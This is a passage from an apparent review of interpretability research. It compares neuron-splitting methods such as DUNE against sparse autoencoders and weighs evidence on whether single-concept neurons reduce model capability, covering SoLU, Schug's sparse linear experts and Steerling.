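| DUNE subunits | 84.3% | 64.9 | 0.34 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 82.9% | 56.9 | 0.32 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 84.3% | 22.6 | 0.08 |
| Transcoder | 79.7% | 35.8 | 0.17 |

DUNE preserves performance, but the algebra guarantees this for any division of the weights, even a random one. The evidence that the subunits are meaningful is in the other two columns, which show a large improvement over the original neurons. Still, a correlation of 0.34 means that one concept predicts a subunit's activation rather poorly. The JumpReLU SAE also kept nearly all its accuracy, but its features were less coherent than the original neurons.

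DUNE adds little processing time. It took 436 milliseconds to process 256 images, compared with 408–416 for standard SAEs and 705 for the transcoder. However, it produces many more units to inspect, and several neurons may have subunits for the same concept. The subunits are also active on most inputs, unlike SAE features, which are usually zero.

The guarantee no longer holds once someone edits a subunit. To test the side effects of editing, the researchers used LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, and suppressed the subunits for one object, such as a cake. At several success rates for removing that object from the description, editing DUNE's subunits preserved more of the other objects than editing whole neurons or SAE features did. This is good evidence that editing subunits has fewer side effects, but the test measures only which objects the descriptions mention.

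### Do single-concept neurons help or hurt capability?

The superposition hypothesis implies that making neurons readable should reduce a network's capability. If a network stores more features than it has neurons, giving each feature its own neuron means losing some features. SoLU's performance without LayerNorm fits this prediction, as does the higher loss that Gao and colleagues saw when they set more weights to zero. But both results have other possible explanations. SoLU also changes the size of the activations, which can make training harder, and a network with fewer connections has less capacity whether or not it uses superposition.

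Other results suggest that readability and capability can improve together, as Cammarata reported for his retrained versions of InceptionV1. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced the MLP layers of language models with a very large pool of simple neurons. A router picks a few for each token, and the layer adds up their outputs:

output = sum over the chosen neurons of g × (input vector · z) × output vector

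Here z is the layer's input and g is the weight the router gives to a neuron. The layer has no activation function like SiLU, so it is linear once the router has chosen. In Schug's largest models, fewer than 0.1% of the weights in these layers are active on any token.

Schug compared this design with ordinary MLPs, SwiGLU layers and two kinds of mixture-of-experts layer, using models of up to 4 billion weights and the same amount of compute for each design. The new layers matched or beat the alternatives. Adding a nonlinear function to each neuron worsened perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1.

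This is strong evidence that an unusually sparse design can be efficient at small scale, but much weaker evidence about single-concept neurons. Schug studied readability only in a four-layer model trained on children's stories, and looked at combinations of active neurons rather than single neurons. Similar combinations handled similar words. For example, the combination for "Max" resembled those for other names, but the one for "wore" had no meaningful neighbours. The largest training runs also used about 10,000 times less compute than Steerling-8B.

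Guide Labs makes the boldest claim, that models become easier to understand as they grow. Models with more compute did better on all four of its measures. Three closely follow what the training rewards, such as identifying the labelled concepts, so their improvement with scale is unsurprising. The fourth is more informative because it measures whether the words a concept promotes match the concept's name, which no training term directly rewards. However, it still concerns the concept layer and not the neurons before it.

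Claims of little or no loss are hard to compare because the researchers held different things equal:

| Method | What the comparison held equal | Largest scale | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm | Weights, data and compute | 50 billion weights | Like a model 0.95 to 1.05 times the size |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Loss | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times more compute for similar ability |
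| Steerling's concept module | Compute, approximately, in the smaller models | 8 billion weights, without a matched ordinary model | Small cost in the smaller models, unclear at full size |
| PRISM | Matched dense models | 1.6 billion weights | From a gain to a loss of 2.5 points |
| Schug's linear neurons | Compute, but not the number of weights | 4 billion weights | Equal or better perplexity |

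Much of the disagreement may depend on whether extra neurons require extra compute. If single-concept neurons require more neurons in total, they will reduce capability in a model of fixed size. A router changes this by letting a model have many more neurons without using more of them on each token. Herbst and colleagues' finding that neurons in mixture-of-experts models have fewer meanings, especially when the router uses a smaller share of the experts, fits this explanation. A mixture-of-experts model still needs memory for all its weights, so a comparison at equal compute can hide a disadvantage for anyone with limited hardware.

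SoLU has the best-controlled comparison at the largest scale, and raters judged its neurons without knowing which model they came from. But the raters looked only at strong activations, and readability improved least in the largest model. A more decisive study would train pairs of models at several sizes with equal compute and test each neuron's description over its whole range of activations. It should also report memory use, since readable networks may need extra neurons.
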